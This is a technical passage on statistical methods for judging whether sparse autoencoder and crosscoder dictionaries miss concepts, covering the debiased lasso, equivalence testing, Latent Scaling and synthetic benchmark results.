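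With more variables than observations, $X^\top X$ has no inverse, so the method needs a substitute. van de Geer, Bühlmann and colleagues (2013), in *On asymptotically optimal confidence regions and tests for high-dimensional models*, regress each variable on all the others with the lasso. Let $z_j$ be the part of $x_j$ that the others fail to predict. The corrected estimate is then

$$\hat b_j = \hat\beta_j + \frac{z_j^\top (y - X\hat\beta)}{z_j^\top x_j} .$$

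The correction counts only the part of the residual that $x_j$ can explain and the other variables can't. Van de Geer and colleagues describe this as essentially the method Zhang and Zhang had proposed.

Javanmard and Montanari (2013), in *Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Regression*, choose $M$ differently. For each variable, they minimize the variance of the corrected estimate while keeping $M X^\top X$ within a fixed distance of the identity matrix. The reason is that the error of the corrected estimate has two parts:

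$$\hat b - \beta = M X^\top \varepsilon - (M X^\top X - I)(\hat\beta - \beta) .$$

The first part is ordinary noise, with a spread that one can calculate. The second is leftover bias, which is small if $M$ is close to an inverse and the lasso estimate was reasonably good. When it is negligible, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true coefficient is

$$\hat b_j \pm 1.96\,\sigma \sqrt{\left[M X^\top X M^\top\right]_{jj}} ,$$

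where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, or a good estimate of it.

The theory requires that no small set of variables comes too close to being linearly dependent, but it doesn't require the irrepresentable condition or a minimum signal. Van de Geer and colleagues also assume that only a few of the other variables help predict each one. Both papers require the number of relevant variables $q$ to be much smaller than $\sqrt{n}/\log p$, where $n$ is the number of observations and $p$ the number of variables. Estimating the coefficients accurately requires only that $q$ be much smaller than $n/\log p$.

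For a crosscoder with 73,728 latents on the 4,608 stacked dimensions of the two Gemma 2 2B models, $n/\log p$ is about 411 and $\sqrt{n}/\log p$ is about 6. Roughly 100 latents are active on a token, which is below the first figure but far above the second, so the theory gives no support for putting confidence intervals on a single token's latent activations.

A crosscoder's decoder directions are a much easier case because the observations are tokens, and researchers can collect tens of millions of them. As Javanmard and Montanari note, ordinary least squares is the method of choice when observations far outnumber variables, and it comes with exact intervals. A researcher could hold the latent activations fixed and regress the base model's activations on all of them together, with no penalty. If a latent had a near-duplicate that fired on almost the same tokens, its interval would be very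 wide, as it should be, because researchers can't tell from the data which of the two latents the base contribution belongs to.

These intervals would still be approximate. Neighboring tokens are not independent observations, and the predictors are not independent of the noise, because a crosscoder's encoder computes the latent activations partly from the base model's activations.

### Testing for absence

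The debiased estimate is almost never exactly zero, so a researcher has to decide what range of values counts as absent. The usual significance test doesn't set that range. *Debiased Estimators in High-Dimensional Regression* (2026), a review and replication of Javanmard and Montanari's work, describes this test, whose null hypothesis is that the coefficient equals zero. Rejecting the hypothesis is evidence that the coefficient is not zero, but failing to reject it may only mean that there was too little data to detect a nonzero coefficient.

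An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim of absence. The researcher first fixes a margin, the largest coefficient that would still be negligible. The researcher may claim absence only if the whole confidence interval lies inside the margin. Suppose the estimate is 0.04 and the margin is 0.05 in either direction:

| Standard error | 95 percent interval | Ordinary test: is the coefficient different from zero? | Equivalence test: is it negligible? |
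|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | −0.019 to 0.099 | Not shown | Not shown |
| 0.005 | 0.030 to 0.0498 | Yes | Yes |

With the larger standard error, the data are compatible with zero and also with a coefficient nearly twice the margin. Someone who looked only at the ordinary test might report that the concept was absent. With the smaller standard error, the coefficient is clearly different from zero but small enough to ignore. Moving from the first row to the second takes about 36 times as many independent observations, because the standard error falls with the square root of their number.

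If the true coefficient is at or beyond the margin, this procedure wrongly declares it negligible at most 2.5 percent of the time. That guarantee holds only if the researcher fixes the margin before seeing the results. A researcher who chose it afterward, such as by picking 0.1 after seeing the first row, could always find a margin wide enough to declare the coefficient negligible.

Testing many latents can also produce many false claims of absence. If 3,176 latents all sat exactly at the margin, a 2.5 percent error rate would produce about 79. Each decoder direction is a vector of 2,304 coefficients, so an interval for a single coefficient is not enough. Van de Geer and colleagues provide intervals that hold for a group of coefficients at once, but bounding each coefficient only loosely bounds the vector's length. If every coefficient were 0.001, the length would be 0.048.

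### Coefficients that selection methods can't settle

Margins are needed even with a selection method that has the oracle property. Its zeros are eventually correct as the sample grows, but the statisticians Hannes Leeb and Benedikt Pötscher showed that this is little help with any particular data set. However much data there is, some nonzero coefficients are too small for a consistent selection method to detect reliably, so no single sample size is large enough for all of them.

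Suppose a simple method sets an estimate to zero if it is below $n^{-1/4}$, and the estimate has standard error $1/\sqrt{n}$. The cut-off has to become a larger multiple of the standard error as $n$ grows, or the method would continue to include irrelevant variables. With 10,000 observations, the standard error is 0.01 and the cut-off is 0.1. A true coefficient of 0.05 is five standard errors from zero, so an ordinary significance test would almost always detect it, but this method almost always reports zero. With a million observations, the method keeps the coefficient of 0.05 but drops one of 0.016, which is sixteen standard errors from zero.

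The oracle property describes what happens to a fixed coefficient as the data grow without limit, but an auditor has a fixed amount of data and doesn't know the coefficient. Removing the shrinkage doesn't solve this problem. In *Variable selection via thresholding*, Ho and Nguyen (2025) analyze a method that discards small estimates and leaves the rest unshrunk, but they still have to assume that every true coefficient exceeds the smallest threshold.

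van de Geer and colleagues prove that their intervals are "honest", meaning that the stated coverage holds across all sufficiently sparse sets of coefficients at once, including those with awkwardly small entries. The intervals can't detect the undetectable, though. As Javanmard and Montanari explain, no test can reliably detect a coefficient much smaller than the noise level divided by $\sqrt{n}$, even when the variables are perpendicular. An equivalence test handles such a coefficient correctly. It supports the statement that the coefficient is below the margin, and it makes no claim that the coefficient is zero.

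### The same repairs in sparse autoencoders

Researchers measured shrinkage in L1-trained SAEs in 2024, using Pythia-70M, a very small open language model. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions were on average less than 90 percent as long as the original activations. The researchers then refit the dictionary by freezing the encoder, giving each latent an adjustable scale, and retraining the scales and the decoder without the L1 penalty. Averaged over the layers, this reduced the squared error by about 9 percent. It also removed about 24 percent of the increase in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) caused by replacing the real activations with reconstructions.

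Freezing the encoder was necessary because retraining it without the penalty made far more latents active. But with the encoder frozen, a latent that was off on a token stayed off. As in regression, the refit therefore corrected shrinkage only in the latents that the penalty had kept.

Gated SAEs, also from 2024, build a similar separation into the network. According to Chaudhry and colleagues, these SAEs reduce shrinkage by computing which latents are active separately from how strongly each one is active. A latent that is wrongly switched off by the first computation still contributes nothing.

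Chaudhry and colleagues' own method, the adaptive elastic net SAE, brings in the adaptive lasso. (An elastic net combines an L1 penalty with a penalty on squares.) The loss for one token is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - \hat x\|_2^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_j w_j f_j(x) + \lambda_2 \sum_j f_j(x)^2 .$$

The squared term limits how much the ideal latent activations can change when the input changes slightly, even when the dictionary contains near-duplicates. With $\lambda_2 = 0.0001$, the value used for Llama 3.1 8B, the activations can change at most about 35 times as much as the input. The squared term also favors splitting a contribution evenly between two identical latents, so neither would be arbitrarily set to zero if their weights $w_j$ were equal.

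The weights are the adaptive part. A true adaptive lasso would need a first estimate for every token, which would be too slow, so training keeps a running average $\bar f_j$ of each latent's activation over all tokens. The weight is

$$w_j = \left(\frac{\bar f_{\text{ref}}}{\bar f_j}\right)^{\gamma},$$

where $\bar f_{\text{ref}}$ is the mean of that average over the most active 5 percent of latents. On Llama, Chaudhry and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5 and limited the weights to between 0.01 and 10. A latent with a hundredth of the reference activity therefore pays ten times the base penalty. (They write at one point that the weights penalize highly active latents more strongly, but the formula does the opposite.)

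A running average can't distinguish a weak concept from a rare one. Suppose the reference average is 0.1. A latent that fires with strength 5 on one token in 10,000 has an average of 0.0005, and its weight reaches the maximum of 10. A latent that fires with strength 0.0005 on every token would get the same weight. Only the second has a weak signal in the lasso's sense. The first could be what an auditor wants to find, such as a concept that appears only in requests for dangerous instructions.

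The weights can also eliminate a latent permanently. If it is rarely active early in training, its average falls towards zero and its penalty rises to the maximum, which then keeps it inactive. To prevent this, Chaudhry and colleagues delay the adaptive weights so that every latent has the same penalty at first. On Llama, they phased the weights in with a warmup of 4,000 steps out of 100,000. This protects latents that start badly by chance, but if a latent takes longer than that to learn a concept, the weights can still eliminate it.

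Chaudhry and colleagues prove that an idealized version of their method identifies the right latents without the irrepresentable condition. They assume that every true latent has an average activation above some positive minimum, which is again a minimum-signal condition. They also assume that the running averages converge to the values that would come from an oracle encoder that already knows which latents are real. The result depends mostly on this second assumption, because it rules out the practical danger that early mistakes push the averages toward other values. The theorem also concerns only which latents belong in the dictionary, so it gives no guarantee about a zero on a particular token.

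Some shrinkage also remains in practice. With about 128 active latents on Pythia-70M, the adaptive SAE's reconstructions had 87.6 percent of the total size of the original activations, compared with 95.4 percent for TopK's.

### Latent Scaling

For crosscoders, the closest thing to a debiasing step is Latent Scaling, which Minder and colleagues developed from the 2024 refit. It takes a latent that the crosscoder calls chat-only and measures how much of that latent the base model's activations contain. The latent's activations $f_j$ and chat direction stay fixed, and a single number scales them to fit a target vector $y_i$ on each token $i$:

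$$\beta_j = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\|y_i - \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}}\right\|^2 = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\, (d_j^{\text{chat}})^\top y_i}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2} .$$

If the latent and the concept are each either on or off, $\beta_j$ is the concept's strength in the target multiplied by the probability that the concept is present when the latent is active.

Minder and colleagues fit this number separately for the base and chat models, then divide the base value by the chat value. They use a ratio because, under superposition, even a latent specific to the chat model may overlap with other concepts in the base model, so its base value need not be zero. A ratio near 0 suggests that only the chat model has the concept, and a ratio near 1 suggests that both models have it equally.

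Different targets give different ratios:

| Ratio | Target in each model | What a high value indicates | Cut-off for a chat-specific latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, $\nu$ | The activation | The base model has the concept | None |
| Error ratio, $\nu^\varepsilon$ | The activation minus the contributions of all other latents | Complete Shrinkage | Below 0.2 |
| Reconstruction ratio, $\nu^r$ | The crosscoder's reconstruction | Latent Decoupling | Below 0.5 |

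A latent has to pass both cut-offs to count as chat-specific. In the earlier example, a concept's true contribution is 1.5 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, but an L1 crosscoder with $\lambda = 0.5$ reports 1.0 and 0. The base model's error still contains the full 0.4. The chat target contains the full 1.5 because the calculation subtracts only the other latents' contributions. The error ratio is therefore $0.4/1.5 = 0.27$, which equals the true ratio, and the latent correctly fails the cut-off for that ratio.

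The two ratios don't separate the two errors perfectly. Suppose both models have a contribution of 1.5, and the crosscoder has split the concept into twin latents, one for each model. The penalty shrinks the base twin's contribution to 1.0, which leaves 0.5 in the base error. The reconstruction ratio is then 1, which correctly indicates Latent Decoupling, but the error ratio is 0.33, so the latent fails both tests although only one error occurred.

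To validate the ratios, Minder and colleagues compared them with how much the scaled latent reduces the reconstruction error in one model relative to the other. The two correlated strongly in their L1 crosscoder. A stricter cut-off on decoder norms can't replace the ratios, because the 100 L1 latents with the lowest error ratios were often not the ones with the most extreme norms.

### How good a correction is it?

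The main problem with an L1 crosscoder's zeros is the penalty's direct effect on the latent, which Latent Scaling removes for the latent it examines. Unlike the debiased lasso, which isolates the part of each variable that the others can't predict, Latent Scaling fits one latent at a time. It subtracts the other latents' contributions as the crosscoder learned them while the latent in question had no base direction.

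Suppose another latent fires on every token where the missing concept occurs and on an equal number of other tokens. During training, its base direction would absorb about half of the concept, because that reduces the error. The error ratio would then miss this half, and the reconstruction ratio, which would include it, has a much looser cut-off.

A concept can therefore pass both tests when it is split between the error and the reconstruction. If the crosscoder shrinks a chat contribution of 1.5 to 1.0, and no other latent carries the concept in the chat model, the base error can contain almost 0.3 of the concept and the base reconstruction almost 0.5. Together these come to nearly 0.8, more than half the true chat contribution. A third cut-off on the overall ratio would catch this case, while regressing the base activations on all the latents together would address the cause.

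Minder and colleagues also don't give a standard error for each ratio or state how often a shared concept would pass the cut-offs. They calibrate the ratios by comparing them with those of shared latents, and in one set of comparisons they count a latent as falsely exclusive when its ratio exceeds 0.6, rather than using the cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.5. To turn the method into an equivalence test, they would need to fix the margin in advance and require the upper end of each ratio's confidence interval to fall below it.

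Sampling noise is probably the smaller problem here. In the earlier example of a base direction fitted to noise, the latent was active on 10,000 tokens and the noise on each was ten times as long as the chat contribution. Only a small share of that noise lies along any one of the 2,304 dimensions, so the standard error of the ratio would be about 0.002, or about 0.02 with only 100 tokens. Dependence between tokens would raise these figures, but for most latents the interval would still be narrow compared with a cut-off of 0.2. However, if the estimate is biased, a narrow interval can exclude the true ratio.

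Some of the bias arises because the fit ignores tokens on which the latent is inactive. If the base model uses the same concept in other contexts, as Minder and colleagues found for some pairs of near-identical directions, the base value can be close to zero, and the latent is then wrongly classified as chat-specific. Like the decoder norms, the fit also averages over the tokens where the latent is active. If the base model represents a concept at full strength on 19 percent of those tokens, the ratio is 0.19, and the latent is still classified as chat-specific.

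The fit also measures only the part of the base model's representation that lies along the chat model's direction. Minder and colleagues don't list this limitation, but it follows from the formula. If the base model stores the concept with equal strength at an angle $\theta$ to the chat direction, the ratio is $\cos\theta$. Beyond about 78 degrees, the ratio drops below 0.2 and the method classifies the concept as chat-specific. Finetuning may rarely rotate a concept that far, and a BatchTopK crosscoder would usually reveal such a concept anyway through the length of the base direction it learns. The danger is greatest with an L1 crosscoder, where a zero base direction and a low ratio can look like independent evidence of absence even though neither is reliable.

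A fit that leaves the direction free would avoid this blind spot. The best-fitting base direction is $\sum_i f_j(x_i)\, y_i / \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2$, and Latent Scaling already computes these sums but keeps only the part along the chat direction. The free fit is noisier, however. In the example with 10,000 tokens, noise alone produced a base direction about 48 times as long as the standard error along a single fixed direction. A researcher could get around this by estimating the direction from half the tokens and measuring the concept's strength along it on the other half.

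## Synthetic tests where the true features are known

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a real language model, so researchers can't count how many a dictionary misses. They can count them if they make the activations themselves. They pick a set of directions to serve as concepts, decide at random which concepts each sample contains and how strongly, and add up the contributions. They train a dictionary on the sums alone and compare it with the original concepts. For a crosscoder, they make two activations per sample and leave some concepts out of one.

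A concept counts as missed if no latent points in nearly the same direction, and researchers choose how close the two directions must be. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept a cosine similarity above 0.8, while Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, requires 0.95. A latent that mixes one unit of a concept with 0.4 units of a perpendicular one has a similarity of 0.93, so it passes the first rule and fails the second. Even a latent with exactly the right direction may be inactive when the concept is present. Among samples that contain the concept, recall is the share on which the latent is active, and the rest are false absences. With a crosscoder, researchers can also count how many shared concepts it labels as exclusive.

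### Concepts that point the same way

Chaudhry and colleagues tested what happens when concepts have similar directions. They placed 1,024 concepts in 256 dimensions and built each direction from a random part of its own, $u_j$, and a random part common to all of them, $v$:

$$d_j \propto \sqrt{1-\rho}\;u_j + \sqrt{\rho}\;v .$$

The similarity between any two concepts is then about $\rho$. Each sample contained exactly 16 concepts, chosen at random, with strengths between 1 and 3. Training used 12.8 million samples, so every concept appeared about 200,000 times and rarity can't explain any failures. No method used the usual techniques for reviving dead latents, such as auxiliary losses or resampling.

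At $\rho = 0$, all the methods worked reasonably well, though TopK already had some dead latents. At $\rho = 0.9$, the results were much worse:

| L0 | Method | Dead latents | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 16 | TopK | 97.7% | 0.470 |
| About 16 | Adaptive elastic net | 40.9% | 0.507 |
| About 32 | TopK | 96.5% | 0.547 |
| About 32 | Adaptive elastic net | 41.0% | 0.665 |

Chaudhry and colleagues describe the plain L1 results only in words. Depending on the settings, L1 training gave either many active latents whose strengths were heavily shrunk or a degenerate sparse solution. The adaptive lasso, which lacks the elastic net's squared term, mostly collapsed to fewer than two active latents per sample. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether L1 or TopK misses more concepts.

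The number of dead latents sets a minimum for the number of missed concepts. If the SAEs had one latent per concept, TopK at an L0 of 16 kept about 24 latents alive and so missed at least 1,000 of the 1,024 concepts. The adaptive elastic net kept about 605 alive and missed at least 419. The real numbers are probably higher. With 16 latents active per sample, the average live TopK latent was active on two thirds of the samples, whereas each concept was present in one sample out of 64.

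So few latents survived because the concepts overlap so heavily. Sixteen concepts with an average strength of 2 add up to a vector about 30 units long in the common direction $v$, while their distinctive parts add up to a vector only about 2.6 units long. A latent's activation before the TopK step therefore depends mostly on the common part, so TopK keeps selecting the same few latents. The lasso would also be unreliable here. If every overlap were exactly 0.9, the total in the irrepresentable condition would be $14.4/14.5$, or 0.993, and small random differences between the overlaps would push it above the limit of 1 for some inactive concepts.

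Only $\rho$ changed between the good results and the bad ones, so the similarity of the directions caused the losses. It is less clear how much of TopK's loss comes from its ranking rule and how much from the lack of revival aids. A similarity of 0.9 between every pair of concepts is extreme. In the TopK SAEs that Chaudhry and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1 8B, some latents were near-duplicates, but the median similarity was about 0.1.

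### Choosing the wrong L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, gave all concepts perpendicular directions, so similar directions could not cause errors. Their smallest test had five concepts in 20 dimensions, each present in 40 percent of samples, for a true L0 of 2. One concept tended to occur together with each of the other four, which were otherwise uncorrelated. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions perfectly. Another SAE started from the correct dictionary but moved away from it when trained with an L0 of 1.8, and the latents for the other four concepts each picked up a component of the first. When the first concept tended to occur without the others, those latents picked up a negative component instead.

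Least squares predicts this. Take two concepts, A and B, each with strength 1 when present, and suppose a latent is on exactly when B is present. If no active latent accounts for A, the latent's best decoder direction is the average activation when it is on minus the average when it is off:

$$d_B + \left[P(A \mid B) - P(A \mid \text{not } B)\right] d_A .$$

If A is present in 60 percent of the samples with B and 20 percent of the others, the latent's direction includes 0.4 units of A, the difference between the two rates. This difference is zero for uncorrelated concepts, and in the experiment the four uncorrelated concepts didn't mix with one another.

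The formula doesn't depend on why A has no active latent. L0 may be too low for A's latent to activate, or the dictionary may be too small to include one. Researchers call the second case feature hedging, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the mixing in their experiments as related to it. Both errors occur only when concepts are correlated.

In a crosscoder, this mixing should make concepts that exist in only one model look more shared. Suppose B exists only in the chat model, A exists in both, and no active latent accounts for A. B's latent then gets a base direction of length 0.4 and a chat direction of length 1.08. Its relative norm difference is 0.81, below the 0.9 cut-off for chat-only latents, so it would not be classified as chat-only.

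Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's larger test had 50 correlated concepts in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. Training with an L0 of 11 recovered the concepts, but training with 5 or 18 didn't. An L0 of 5 was worse because it affected every latent, whereas many latents were still correct at 18. An SAE that started with an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 during training learned the right concepts, but one that started at 2 and went up to 11 kept many wrong ones. JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent is active only above a learned threshold, behaved similarly.

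Reconstruction error doesn't show when L0 is too low. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an SAE with the true concepts as its dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the loss. They suggest looking instead at the average similarity between pairs of decoder directions, which in their toy data was lowest at the true L0. From related checks on Gemma 2 2B, they conclude that most SAEs in common use have an L0 that is too low. If so, many concepts may be missing from TopK-style dictionaries because of the choice of $k$, which a researcher can change.

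### Larger tests

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a standard benchmark with 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, about 34 of which are active at a time. The most common concept can appear in up to 40 percent of samples and the rarest in about one in 2,000. Two thirds of the concepts belong to hierarchies, where a specific concept can occur only if its more general parent does. A concept's similarity to its nearest neighbor averages 0.15, the level they estimate a billion concepts would produce in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

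They trained five kinds of SAE, including L1 and BatchTopK, at L0 values from 15 to 45, and none was perfect. Matryoshka SAEs, which also train smaller portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, matched the true concepts best but reconstructed activations poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations better, but their latents were no more accurate. These SAEs choose latents one at a time and subtract each contribution before choosing the next. This should help with the overlaps that a one-pass encoder ignores, but the extra flexibility also let the SAEs fit interference between concepts. Using a better encoder during training can therefore make the learned dictionary worse.

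The benchmark's scores are a poor measure of how many concepts a dictionary misses. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents for 16,384 concepts, because real dictionaries are also thought to be smaller than the number of concepts, so it must miss at least 12,288. But the scores average over latents or matched pairs, and a dictionary could get full marks while three quarters of the concepts had no latent. The standard configuration also combines a small dictionary with correlation and hierarchy, so researchers can't tell from a low score alone which of these caused it, though they can switch them off one at a time. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* uses the same data to check whether the scores people use on real language models track true quality.

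Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that under certain conditions a small dictionary approximately recovers the most prevalent concepts, and that larger dictionaries also recover less prevalent ones. The conditions include a suitable L0 and a reconstruction error within a constant factor of the best possible. If this holds in practice, a missing latent is often a sign that the concept is rare, so it offers little reassurance to an auditor looking for rare behavior. The theory also predicts that a general concept can disappear as the dictionary grows and more specific concepts replace it, then return when the dictionary is larger still.

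An SAE can miss nearly all the true features even with enough latents and the right L0. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with 3,200 concepts in 100 dimensions, where the SAEs had 3,200 latents and the correct L0 of 20. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67 to 73 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the concepts. TopK recovered nearly all of them in what the paper calls the constant setting. Since the dictionary size and L0 matched the truth, this difference points to the sparsity rule, so TopK and BatchTopK may make different errors.

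Plascencia ran a similar test on L1 SAEs, with 256 concepts in 64 dimensions. When no concepts were nested (a nested concept occurs only when its partner does), about eight were active at a time. Across 200 training runs, the reconstruction error was at most about 0.1 percent of the signal, yet no run recovered all the concepts. The best combination of settings recovered 3.6 percent of them on average. Another 3,300 runs, which used a faster training method and covered more settings, did no better than 4.6 percent.

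Dictionary size had the largest effect on how many concepts were recovered. Doubling it from 256 to 512 latents at the same penalty raised the share of concepts recovered from 0.1 to 3.6 percent. Nesting had little effect in the faster runs, where the best result was 4.6 percent with no nested pairs and 4.5 percent when every concept belonged to one. Plascencia tried doubling the training time in only one combination of settings, and it didn't help.

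In these failures, the dictionaries missed concepts because they had learned other directions, as in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's runs with too high an L0. The penalty was too small for these to be the false zeros described in lasso theory. The largest penalty in the grid was 0.01, which with perpendicular directions would remove only contributions below 0.01, and the active concepts had strengths between 1 and 2. With this penalty and no nesting, about 123 of the 256 latents were active on an average sample, compared with about eight true concepts. A much stronger penalty might have given different results, and Plascencia didn't test TopK.

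The tests also differ in how much room they leave for recovery. The table compares the number of dimensions with the compressed-sensing threshold $k\log(N/k)$, leaving out the constant, for $N$ concepts with $k$ active:

| Data | $N$ | $k$ | Dimensions | Dimensions ÷ $k\log(N/k)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | 3,200 | 20 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Plascencia, no nesting | 256 | 8 | 64 | 2.3 |
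| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, benchmark | 16,384 | 34 | 768 | 3.7 |
| Chaudhry and colleagues, $\rho = 0$ | 1,024 | 16 | 256 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B crosscoder (latents, not concepts) | 73,728 | 100 | 4,608 | 7.0 |

The two tests with the worst recovery are also the most crowded. Crowding can't be the whole explanation, because TopK did well in the most crowded test, but it is a reason not to apply the failure rates from these tests directly to a real crosscoder.

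### Concepts that only one model has

Standard crosscoders tend to learn shared latents because their joint loss rewards latents that help reconstruct both models. To counter this, Jiralerspong and Bricken designed the dedicated feature crosscoder, which reserves some latents for each model. When comparing models A and B, it encodes and reconstructs A's activations using only the shared latents and the latents reserved for A. Errors in reconstructing B's activations send no gradient to A's reserved latents, so nothing pushes those latents to become shared.

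The test used 2,048 concepts in 256 dimensions, of which 51 existed only in model A and 51 only in model B. To imitate two different architectures, the researchers passed model B's concept directions through a random linear map and added a shift. Concepts varied in how often they occurred, and their occurrences were correlated. The researchers trained on 800 million pairs of activations and averaged the results over five random seeds.

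The two baselines were a standard BatchTopK crosscoder and a "designated shared" crosscoder adapted from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues. The designated shared version forces a tenth of its latents to have the same direction in both models and lets them be active more often. These latents are meant to absorb what the models have in common, leaving the rest of the dictionary free to represent differences.

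The dedicated crosscoder recovered a larger share of the exclusive concepts than either baseline, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than concepts. Dictionary size and the preference for shared latents therefore both contributed to the baselines' misses. The dedicated crosscoder also usually had a higher false-positive rate. The test doesn't isolate the effect of correlation, because correlation was present throughout.

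Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that this is a good tradeoff for safety auditing, because missing a concept is worse than flagging one too many. That is reasonable if the goal is to find new behaviors to investigate, but the tradeoff is bad for claims of absence. Some of the false positives are latents that match no concept, but the rest are shared concepts that the crosscoder has assigned to one model, so they falsely appear to be absent from the other.

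The design makes some of these errors hard to avoid. If a researcher reserves 100 latents for a model with 51 exclusive concepts, at least 49 of them must be dead, duplicate another latent, match nothing or represent a shared concept. In the last case, the design sets the shared concept's direction in the other model to zero. In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, each model's reserved latents included some for hacking instructions and some for sexually explicit text, although the two models refuse such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that "exclusive" refers to a particular representation and doesn't mean that the other model lacks the concept.

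In all three kinds of crosscoder, exclusive concepts took longer to learn than shared ones, and the delay was shortest in the dedicated version. This is consistent with the loss, since learning an exclusive concept reduces the error in only one model. If training stops early, a crosscoder could therefore lack a latent for something that finetuning added, even if the dictionary has room for it.

A crosscoder can also label a concept as shared when only one model has it. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested a crosscoder whose entries are small groups of directions, called blocks, on 64 shared concepts and 32 exclusive to each model. It often put a concept from one model and an unrelated concept from the other in the same block. This is possible because a block has several activations, and each model can use different ones. An entry in an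 ordinary crosscoder has a single activation for both models, so it could represent both concepts only if they always occurred together with the same strength. Reserving blocks for each model made these pairings much rarer.

### What synthetic concepts leave out

In nearly all of these tests, each concept is a single fixed direction, and activations are sums of such directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a "controlled lower-bound test" for this reason. A method that fails it is unlikely to work on a real model, and a method that passes may still not work there. Some real concepts seem to lie on curves, such as the days of the week on a circle. SAEs tend to cover a curve with many latents, so it is unclear what it would mean for a dictionary to contain or lack such a concept.

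Synthetic exclusive concepts are also completely absent from the other model, whereas finetuning may strengthen a weak concept or make an existing one fire in new contexts. Jiralerspong and Bricken's test gives each shared concept the same activation strength in both models, and all its crosscoders use BatchTopK, so it can't measure how often an L1 penalty removes a weak base direction. A direct test of Complete Shrinkage would include shared concepts with contributions of, say, 1.5 in one model and 0.4 in the other, and count how many an L1 crosscoder labels as exclusive.

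Even with perfectly realistic concepts, the reliability of an "exclusive" label would depend on how many exclusive concepts the researcher put in. Suppose a crosscoder finds 80 percent of exclusive concepts and wrongly labels 2 percent of shared ones as exclusive. If 102 of the 2,048 concepts are exclusive, about a third of its exclusive labels would be wrong. If only 10 are, more than four fifths would be wrong. Nobody knows the true proportion of exclusive concepts for a real pair of models.

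## Concepts with no latent in a single model's dictionary

Researchers can check whether a dictionary has latents for concepts that the model demonstrably has. Anthropic did this in 2024 using L1 SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs in the largest SAE. London has 32 boroughs, so about 13 were missing from the dictionary.

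To look for a concept, the researchers gave Claude a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noted the five most active latents on the last token. Claude then wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether the explanation was specific to the concept. A latent for mid-20th-century physicists in general didn't count as a Feynman latent.

### Rare concepts

Whether a concept gets its own latent depends heavily on how often it occurs. The researchers took between 100 and 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name appeared in text like the SAEs' training data. In all three SAEs, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The largest SAE had only about 12 million live latents, so a concept had an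 even chance if it occurred slightly less than once per 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents to have an even chance.

If the rule also held for the crosscoder with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B, that crosscoder would usually lack a latent for any concept that appears less than once in about 74,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel.

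The researchers couldn't tell whether Claude's training data or the SAEs' mattered, because the two were similar. If the SAE's data matters, a researcher can fix the problem by training the SAE on text that mentions the concept more often. Peng and colleagues, whose theory predicts that dictionaries recover the most prevalent concepts first, trained SAEs on different collections of text and found that any two shared between 26 and 59 percent of their directions. Random initialization alone would cause some of that difference, but the choice of text probably explains part of it.

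Rarity has the same effect on image models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes an SAE trained on bird photographs that had no dedicated latent for purple underparts, which appear in very few of the pictures. The paper also reports that the best match between a concept and a latent improved steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents, even for an untrained SAE. A larger dictionary gives more chances of a lucky match, so a fixed cut-off for counting a concept as found becomes easier to pass.

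A concept without its own latent can still be present in the reconstruction. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Someone looking for one latent per concept would wrongly conclude that New York City is missing.

### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary has latents for some concepts that a smaller one lacks. Anthropic's SAEs with 4 million and 34 million latents had a group of latents about earthquakes, and the researchers found no counterpart near the same place in the smallest SAE. But many of the extra latents split concepts that the smaller dictionary already had. One "San Francisco" latent in the smallest SAE became two in the next and eleven in the largest. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that when researchers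 double the size of a dictionary, only about a third of the latents in the larger one represent new concepts.

Feature splitting, in which several specific latents replace a general one, can remove the general concept from the dictionary. For example, a latent for punctuation marks might split into latents for commas, periods and question marks. Each of these contains the punctuation direction, but none fires on punctuation in general.

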